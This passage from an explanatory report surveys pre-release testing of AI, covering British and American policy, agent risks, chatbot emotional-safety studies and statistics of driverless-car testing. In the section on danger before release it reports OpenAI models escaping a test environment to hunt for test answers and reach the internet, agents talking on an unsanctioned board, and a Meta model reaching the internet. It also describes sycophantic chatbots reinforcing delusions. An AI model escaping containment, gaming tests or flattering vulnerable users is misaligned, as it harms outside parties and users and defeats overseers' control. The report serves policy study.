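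Voluntary testing has advantages. Companies may share more with a partner than with an inspector, and the institute can change its tests every month without waiting for Parliament. An official body may also have access to classified knowledge about weapons that company testers lack. These advantages last only as long as the company finds it worthwhile to cooperate. A company has the strongest reason to stop cooperating when its model is particularly worrying or a rival is about to release first.

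A committee of British MPs examined these limits in the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It praised AISI's work but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that it hears about incidents, or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several of them concern testing:

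- The government has no legal power to obtain access to a model.
- No one has to verify a company's safety claims independently.
- Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- No one can restrict or halt a release.
- Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable.

The gaps depend on one another. If Parliament gave AISI a right of access but gave no one the power to halt a release, AISI could describe a danger accurately and the release could still go ahead. If Parliament created a power to halt releases without defining acceptable risk, companies would not know what they had to show, and ministers might give in to whoever lobbied hardest. The committee thinks such decisions belong to a government accountable to Parliament, not to developers.

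It proposes combining several kinds of law, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also proposes an international convention, partly because most of the developers concerned are in the United States and China. Britain could require pre-release evidence before a model is sold to British customers, but that would do little about a model its developer has put online for anyone to download.

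According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. More legal powers would solve only part of that problem. The tests also need to be broader, because an institute that mainly tests whether models help with weapons and hacking may never check whether an image generator will undress people.

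Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that people who consider AISI sufficient misunderstand its job, because it can neither compel a company to engage with it nor respond to a serious risk it finds. The government has mostly preferred to regulate AI where people use it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain has not announced any compulsory testing before release.

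### Three proposals for the United States

No American federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release, as the Future of Life Institute's proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act* points out. The institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published the proposal on 4 December 2026. The act would require independent safety tests before developers use or release certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

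Senators have been negotiating a bill that leaves more to the developer. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on the talks. The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

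A duty of care alone does not require any specific test. A company that had tested nothing would struggle to argue that it had been careful, but a court might not consider the question until after a disaster. The power to block a release adds a decision before the system is released, so it matters who would test it.

Anthropic circulated a third proposal in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

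The Senate draft would let the government act first and leave the company to sue, while Anthropic's bill would make the government persuade a judge first. That requirement protects developers from officials who block a model for political reasons, which is a reasonable fear. But it is hard to show before release that a risk is "imminent." A model that could help someone build a weapon poses no imminent risk until someone intends to use it, and by then it may be too late to withdraw the model.

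Speed matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a court bans one a week after release, copies will already be on thousands of computers. The House of Commons committee lists the lack of safeguards for these irreversible releases as a separate gap, and such releases are probably the strongest argument for requiring approval in advance.

Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would override some state laws. Anthropic later said that its wording on this was too imprecise and that it would rewrite it. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law is worthwhile only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The three frontier laws hardly form a patchwork for now, since they largely copy one another, but they could diverge. The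 GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 state bills on AI of all kinds, of which 150 became law. A federal law that replaced SB 315 with a vaguer duty would make the rules uniform but remove the country's only compulsory audits.

Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, makes a different objection, that because companies already use AI in many industries, managing the risks there is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and the models' developers cannot do it alone. This is true of many ordinary harms. For example, a hospital is better placed than OpenAI to find out whether an AI agent misreads its prescriptions. But a hospital cannot find out whether the same model would help someone make a nerve agent, and a hospital regulator would not think to check. Only the developer,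 or someone it gives access to, can test the model without its safeguards before release.

Politics may settle the question before these arguments are resolved. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want strict rules, but the president prefers light ones and could veto any bill. Londono sees this as a chance for a modest compromise.

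### Why software agents strain the rules

A software agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a company's payment system. These tools largely determine what harm it can do. For example, a model that mistakes a paid invoice for an unpaid one will only give a wrong answer if all it can do is write text, but it could pay the invoice again if it has access to the payment system.

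Developers cannot test every combination of tools and permissions that customers might give a model. If there are 20 tools, and the model can have no access, permission to read, or permission to make changes for each, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, and each new tool triples that number. A developer could test the most permissive combination, but that might miss a dangerous mistake that occurs with an unusual pair of tools.

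Agents also take many steps on one task, so small error rates add up. If a model makes a serious mistake in one action out of 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, a task of 500 actions has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one. A developer that tested only single answers would rate this model 99.9 percent reliable, even though it would often make serious mistakes on long tasks.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with part of this problem. Signatories must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including similar tools, but this covers only the uses the developer expects. If a customer later connects the model to a payment system, the developer may never have tested the model with one. The customer has built a new AI system, which the EU AI Act's testing rules cover only if it is high-risk. A general office assistant usually is not, so the customer usually has no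 duty under the Act to test it.

SB 53 leaves a similar gap. Developers must publish a new report when they substantially modify a model, and each developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Connecting an unchanged model to new tools probably does not count as a substantial modification. The law also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Suppose an agent shuts down a water plant because a faulty sensor program reports a flood. The developer would blame the program, and the program's maker would say that the agent should have checked the report before acting on it.

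Testers can get more useful results by separately testing what the model could do at worst, with every tool and no safeguards, and what the finished agent can do with the permissions it will really have. To test the worst case, AISI gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking in some of its cyber tests. eWeek notes that such results do not apply directly to normal customers, who use the model with its filters on. The finished agent therefore needs its own test. The model's developer can test the worst case, but often only the customer can test the finished agent.

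Simple limits outside the model reduce reliance on it, as the satellite navigation check does for an aircraft's runway detector. If the bank's own software blocks any payment over €100 without a person's approval, the limit applies whichever model the agent uses. Such limits suit payments better than research or programming, where it is harder to say in advance which actions are dangerous.

### Danger before release

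A model can do harm before its developer releases it. Employees may use it for months to write code and run experiments, sometimes with wider access to the company's computers than any customer would get. Someone could steal the model, or it could interfere with the systems meant to monitor it.

Tests can also go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. The models were looking for the answers to the test. According to eWeek, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure, reached the internet and combined weaknesses in both companies' systems. In a letter included in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee wrote that several agents had also communicated through an unsanctioned message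 board, and asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

In August Meta reported a similar case. A security firm had set up a test incorrectly, and a Meta model reached the internet and exploited a weakness in an outside service. The owners of these services, like people who share the road with a prototype car, had not agreed to take part in a test.

A duty that begins at release does not cover either incident. SB 53 also imposes some duties on internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The state keeps these summaries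 confidential. Illinois will require similar ones, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

The duties the EU imposes apply to models that a company puts on the market, though they can extend to risks that arise during development. They may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, unless the company needs it to provide a service to others or the model affects people's rights.

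The Future of Life Institute's proposal would close this gap by requiring tests before a company uses a dangerous system itself. But nobody can test a model without running it, so the law would have to distinguish a contained test from ordinary internal work. A workable rule might let developers run a new model only on isolated computers until it passed certain tests, then widen its access in steps. Someone would also have to check the isolation, because OpenAI and Meta presumably believed their computers were isolated when they were not.

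## How can emotional and mental safety be tested?

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies called for tests of emotional safety in 2018 but did not suggest a method. Researchers have since developed several, mostly for chatbots. China now requires providers of AI companions to assess their safety before launch. From July 2027, California will require the same for chatbots that children use, but neither sets a pass mark.

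Researchers and lawmakers worry mainly about five psychological harms:

- Dependence: someone feels they need the chatbot, or withdraws from other people.
- Distress: a conversation leaves someone more anxious or hopeless than before.
- Reinforced delusions: the chatbot agrees with a user who wrongly believes that the neighbours are spying on them.
- Encouragement of self-harm: the chatbot approves of a user's plan to hurt themselves, or fails to direct them to help.
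- Manipulation: the chatbot uses flattery or guilt to influence a decision or to keep someone talking.

Psychological harm often builds up over weeks, so it can't be measured in a single test the way an engineer measures the force of a robot arm's impact. A chatbot that says "I'm always here for you" may be kind on the first evening, but hearing it every night for months may be unhealthy. The same words also affect people differently. Reassurance calms most people, but it can feed the compulsions of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Cause is also hard to establish. If heavy users are lonely, the chatbot may have made them so, or they may have sought it out because they were already lonely.

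### Scripts and simulated users

In the simplest test, developers script messages that a distressed person might send, and clinicians score the chatbot's replies. Because the messages stay the same, developers can check whether an update has made the chatbot worse at responding to a mention of suicide.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* that most automated tests of emotional and mental safety stop after one reply, that companies can tune their models to questions they know, and that existing tests focus on openly harmful answers. Such a test would probably catch a chatbot that recommends self-harm, but not one that agrees a little more each day that the user's family is against them.

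SIM-VAIL uses three AI models. One plays a vulnerable user, the second is the chatbot being tested, and the third scores the chatbot's replies. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

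Concerning behaviour was widespread, though newer models generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. It was worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. Often the chatbot was offering support that would suit most people. Enthusiasm may help a nervous person start a business, but it can be disastrous for a manic person who has not slept for three nights and wants to invest all their savings.

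The researchers also simulated healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots scored significantly better with them. A company that tests its chatbot only on healthy employees could therefore miss much of the danger.

The scoring is inexact. Twenty-seven clinicians rated some of the exchanges, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the AI scorer's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pairs of clinicians agreed less, at 0.41. The AI scorer is about as reliable as another clinician, but a chatbot's result could depend on which clinicians its developer asked.

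Scores also depend on which models act as the simulated user and the scorer. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 when Anthropic's own models filled both roles and 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 did. Both scores were better than the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but if the pass mark had been 1.5, Claude would have passed only the first test.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) validated VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and examined whether its simulated users were convincing. Clinicians read the conversations and judged how much risk each simulated user expressed. Their judgments matched the level the designers intended in 71.6 percent of 208 ratings. In 53 of the other 59, they saw less risk than intended. When a chatbot fails to react to a supposedly suicidal user, the simulated user may therefore sometimes have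 shown few signs of risk.

Simulations are cheap, quick and harmless to patients, so they suit testing before release. They can show that a chatbot can respond badly to a certain kind of person, but not how often this will happen or whether it will leave anyone worse off. SIM-VAIL instructed its simulated users to provoke failures, which most real users don't try to do.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

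Researchers have to study people to find out how a chatbot affects them. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign participants to different versions, so later differences between the groups are more likely to come from the chatbot.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people, whose average age was about 40. The researchers, seven from the MIT Media Lab and four from OpenAI, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. There were nine groups, each combining one mode of conversation (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with one task (discussing anything they liked, personal subjects such as gratitude, or impersonal ones such as the history of technology).

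Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in which group? | Result after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent, but the advantage faded with heavy use |
| Personal or open-ended conversations | Yes | People in personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent |
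| More or fewer minutes a day | No | Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and saw less of other people |
| Before or after the trial | No, everyone used a chatbot | People were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less |

The finding about heavy use is the most worrying and one of the hardest to interpret. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup. To test whether heavy use itself makes people lonelier, a trial would have to assign the amount of use at random. This trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the overall changes could reflect holidays or the season.

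The apparent advantage of voice also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers compared people who had chatted for the same amount of time, but voice itself seems to have made people chat longer. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. A developer deciding whether to add a voice needs to know its total effect, including any harm from the extra time.

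The four-week trial of 981 people was too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one user out of 10,000 over four weeks, a trial of that size would have only about a 9 percent chance of including a single case. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 10,000 cases. Four weeks is also a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months. ChatGPT was already on sale when the trial took place.

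Some effects appear much faster. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Stanford research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it. Users also came to trust such chatbots more, which makes customer satisfaction a poor measure of emotional safety.

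### Watching real users

Monitoring after release can cover people whom no trial would include. A company can count complaints, very long sessions and messages about suicide, and compare the counts before and after an update.

California will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but these counts can be misleading. If referrals double, the chatbot may have upset more people, gained more users or become better at noticing distress. The same law requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that the law gives no guidance on which are suitable. Monitoring also requires scanning very private conversations, and it cannot protect the first people a chatbot harms.

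### What China requires before launch

Laws on chatbots impose several kinds of duty, but only a duty to test or assess makes developers look for psychological harm before release. For example, a notice that the user is talking to a machine can be accurate even if the chatbot makes people miserable.

China published draft rules on human-like AI in late December 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as a significant expansion from controlling online content to addressing addiction and other psychological harm. The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction.

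According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers of these services in China must assess their safety before launch and send a report to the provincial internet authority. They must do so again after significant technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

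The report must explain how the provider recognises users in extreme emotional states, responds to emergencies and protects children and elderly people. It must also give the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, which a provider can only guess before launch. The law firm's list does not include measuring whether users become dependent, although the rules forbid providers from inducing dependence. A provider could probably describe its safeguards thoroughly in the report without having tested them on anyone.

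The rules exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, as long as they offer no ongoing emotional interaction. But people can also come to rely on an assistant that does not act as a friend. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavy users who discussed impersonal subjects became more dependent than heavy users who chose their own subjects.

### American laws on companion chatbots

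California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is a machine if users might think otherwise, to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and to report to the state each year from July 2027. It does not require testing before release.

Its successor, Adam's Law, does require an assessment. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably applies to some general assistants too, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*.

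From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use such a chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. The text of the law, published by CalMatters (2026), requires the company to summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each type of harm and describe its methods. If the company used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. The law does not name a test, and "any evaluation" leaves some doubt about how much testing a company has to do.

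Existing chatbots need an independent audit by January 2029, and chatbots first released after that need one before release. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, although a small company's companion app could be just as harmful to the children who use it.

New York bans certain chatbot features instead of requiring tests. Its 2025 law requires notices and a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal users. A second law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits twelve features for users under 18 from January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists them, including flattery, claims to have human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The ban gives developers a strong reason to test, because they can hardly find out whether a chatbot flatters teenagers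 any other way, but they need not document any tests or show them to anyone.

### Mental health in EU product law

The EU deals with mental health mainly through its general laws. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers to analyse a consumer product's risks before selling it. The regulation's introduction cites the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental well-being, and mentions the risks that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. The maker of a talking teddy bear should therefore consider whether a child might become distressed when the bear stops answering.

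The regulation does not prescribe a psychological test, and manufacturers carry out the analysis themselves. It defines a product as an "item", so how it applies to a chatbot on a website is less clear. The AI Act bans some seriously harmful manipulation, but its testing rules for high-risk systems do not normally cover companion chatbots.

| Law | Test or assess before release | Disclose | Add safeguards | Report to authorities |
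|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI | Safety assessment | That users are talking to AI | Help in emergencies, limits for children, reminders after two hours | The assessment |
| California, SB 243 | No | That users are talking to AI | Suicide procedure | Yearly, from July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Risk assessment from July 2027, some audits from 2029 | A child safety policy and notices to children | Time limits, parental controls, crisis help | Audit summaries |
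| New York, 2025 | No | That users are talking to AI | Suicide procedure | No |
| New York, 2026 | No | No separate duty | Age checks and twelve banned features | No |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Internal risk analysis | Warnings and instructions | The product must be safe | Serious accidents |

### Children and vulnerable adults

Most of the special protections in these laws depend on age. China forbids virtual partners and virtual family members for everyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Adam's Law limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Time limits may reduce dependence, but they cannot replace testing, since the chatbots tested in SIM-VAIL got worse within ten exchanges.

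Adam's Law also defines psychological harm as severe, foreseeable harm to "a reasonable child". A company could read this as permission to test with typical children in mind. A child who is already depressed might react very differently, and the law exists in large part to protect such children.

Vulnerable adults get less protection. China requires safety warnings for elderly users and help for anyone in a crisis, and both American states require suicide procedures. But chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and neither condition is limited to the young or the old. A chatbot often cannot tell who has these conditions, and asking every user for a diagnosis would be intrusive. Developers therefore need to test how the ordinary version treats such people.

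### Is it ethical to test for psychological harm on people?

A trial that looks for psychological harm may cause it. Before the MIT and OpenAI trial began, an ethics board approved the plan, and the researchers registered their questions so they could not later choose questions to fit the results. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

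These precautions were reasonable for adults who mostly chatted for a few minutes a day. It would be much harder to justify giving suicidal teenagers a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Yet if researchers leave out everyone at risk, the company learns how the chatbot affects those people only after release, when no clinician is watching.

Developers could start with simulated users, fix the failures they find, and then study healthy adults before inviting people with a history of mental illness. Clinicians would monitor that last group, and the trial would have rules for ending early. Developers could also randomly assign some participants extra protection, such as shorter sessions or a less flattering chatbot, and compare them with participants using a version already on sale, so nobody would face more danger than an ordinary customer. Children would need a parent's permission and should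 be able to refuse for themselves.

Consent is a particular problem in tests of manipulation. People who know that a chatbot will try to flatter them into a decision may resist it, but researchers who hide this interfere with participants' minds, which is much the kind of interference that the right to mental integrity is supposed to prevent. Researchers can reduce the problem by using trivial decisions and explaining the test's purpose afterwards.

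Adam's Law does require one kind of test with real children. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must check whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety controls. This is much safer than testing for depression, but it shows only whether the controls are usable.

### No recognised certificate

No recognised certificate states that a chatbot or robot is emotionally safe. SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH produce research results, and providers in China submit self-assessments. California's auditors will examine whether a company has followed Adam's Law. The law has two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on what happens to another bill. In one version, the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. That certification would cover an audit of the company's policies and practices, not the emotional safety of its chatbot.

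A chatbot that diagnoses or treats mental illness can be a medical device, and Adam's Law forbids other chatbots from attempting this with children. But a regulator's approval of a therapy program for adults with mild depression would not cover a lonely teenager who used it as a friend. A certifier of emotional safety would have to decide which users to test, for how long, and how many bad conversations to allow. Clinicians do not yet agree reliably on which conversations are bad.

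## How much can tests before release prove?

Tests are good at finding failures that happen often. If a hospital delivery robot hits a dummy in one run out of ten, fifty runs have a 99.5 percent chance of revealing the fault. If it hits someone once in a million runs, fifty runs will almost certainly not reveal it. Many of the harms that worry regulators are rare failures like this.

A short calculation gives the number of failure-free trials a tester needs. Suppose a system fails with probability R in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − R and through n trials with probability (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Rn) when R is small. To be confident to a level C that the true failure rate is below R, the tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate R would get through them all with a probability of only 1 − C:

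e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / R

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below R, a tester needs about 3/R trials without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A robot with a failure rate at or above that limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of such a record, which is different from saying that the tested robot has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

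*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

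Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer, and the smaller the improvement, the longer it takes. The study's estimates, in miles, are:

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' failure rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
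| 20 percent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers and that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they cause only 5 percent fewer, the required distance is 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a twenty-year test could end up comparing the cars with drivers and vehicles that are no longer on the road.

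Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove before release, through test driving alone, that their cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure, but measuring them still requires a lot of driving for a company that has not yet released a product.

### What one software change does to the sample

The calculation holds only if every trial tests the same system. Engineers who discover a fault after 200 million miles will correct it, and any later miles will test a slightly different system. For example, a change that stops the car from braking for steam rising out of manholes might also make it slower to brake for a pedestrian in a pale coat. The first 200 million miles would not reveal this, because they were driven before the change.

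Miles driven before an update are still some evidence about the new release, because most of the software is unchanged. Engineers have to judge how much weight to give those miles, since it can't be calculated from the formula. If a company discarded them at each update, it would never finish testing. The study's fleet of a hundred cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month, so with a new release every month, a month without a death would show only that the current release kills fewer than about 164 people per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Counting all the old miles in full, however, would credit each release with its predecessors' record, including the record of parts that the update had changed.

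### 271 million driverless miles

The best evidence on driverless cars now comes from actual use. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless fleet, reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026.

| Vehicles in crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
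|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent below the benchmark rate, and those that injured cyclists were 86 percent below it. So in these cities, the cars do not seem to have protected their passengers by putting other people at greater risk. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries compared with an expected 169.

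The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo built the human benchmark from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once per 100 miles has the same rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if its rate were compared with the human rate of crashes per mile.

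Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. The correction uses a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without it, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 percent below the benchmark. The other two measures have no such correction.

Other limits are harder to remove. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones. It does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although the crash reports are public and the method appeared in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty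 Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This favors Waymo in injury comparisons, because a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. But airbag deployments, which depend less on how many people are aboard, fell just as far, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The article *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, but the two studies cover different miles and different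 kinds of crash. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical of the institute's result, because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones.

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. The evidence is weaker for deaths, which the company counts together with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the RAND study. Waymo's cars also drove their miles on successive software releases.

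None of this evidence was available when the first driverless cars went into service. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough before releasing it, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

### Ways to need fewer miles

Testers learn very little from most miles because nothing happens in them. In a scenario test, engineers skip those miles and stage the dangerous moment. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once in a million miles, and the car fails to stop in one such case out of 1,000. It would then hit a child once in a billion miles. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 3 billion miles of ordinary driving without hitting a child, or 3,000 test-track runs in which the car always stops.

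The saving depends on what the testers know about traffic. A car's total failure rate can be written as

f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + u

where each f is how often a situation arises per mile, each p is the probability that the car fails in it, and u is the failure rate in situations nobody has listed. Scenario tests measure only the p's. The f's have to come from traffic records, and no scenario test can measure u. Three thousand runs with the same dummy in the same light are also not 3,000 independent trials, because the software will probably react the same way each time.

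In simulation, engineers can easily vary the light, the speed and the child's path. This works if the simulated car fails whenever the real one would, so the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. Engineers can compare simulated runs with real ones, but most of their recordings show ordinary driving rather than the rare events for which they most need the simulator. Running more simulations does not help, because every run contains the simulator's errors.

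Other road users are hard to simulate too. When engineers replay recorded traffic and the simulated car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind it continues at its recorded speed. The replay then shows a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided. Engineers can instead simulate other drivers who react, but then they have to show that those drivers behave like people.

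Testers can also count a more frequent event in place of a rare one. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead of deaths (Bishop (2016), *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*). He argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and that a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this works only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. A fleet that doesn't drive in heavy rain could pass easily.

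The substitute also has to keep the same relation to the real harm. For Waymo it apparently does not, since the insurers' study found 68 percent fewer crashes of all kinds, while the company's own data show 95 percent fewer serious ones. Counting all crashes would have understated the benefit. With another company's software, which might avoid small bumps but occasionally misread a junction at speed, counting all crashes could hide a danger. This is an even greater concern with near misses, which are a further step away from deaths.

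The remaining option is to release the system in stages and learn from each stage. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, along with rules that regulators review on a fixed schedule as evidence comes in. A first fleet of fifty cars, each driving 80,000 miles a year, would cover 4 million miles in a year. If nobody were injured, that would be just enough to show an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers.

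However, a regulator should not make this a condition for expanding the fleet. Human drivers would cause about three reported injuries over that distance. Cars twice as safe would still cause 1.5 on average, so they would fail a no-injury test about four times out of five, and the delay would lead to more deaths. A better rule would set in advance how many injuries, and of what kind, should stop the expansion. Staged release also relies on each stage resembling the last, which may not be true if the cars move from Phoenix to a city with snow.

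### A certificate for a black box

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a newer proposal, aims to give regulators a number they can enforce. It would certify AI systems statistically, without anyone having to look inside them. First, a public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers would then calculate whether a particular system stays below that probability. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the developers of many systems both decide what risk is acceptable and measure it themselves.

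The calculation uses an existing method called RoMA. For a network that has to recognise obstacles so that a car can brake, it would work like this:

1. Testers take a picture that the network recognises correctly and make many slightly altered copies at random, within the permitted range.
2. For each copy, they record how much confidence the network gives to its strongest wrong answer.
3. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If not, they apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
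4. From the fitted curve, they calculate how often a random alteration would push a wrong answer past the limit.

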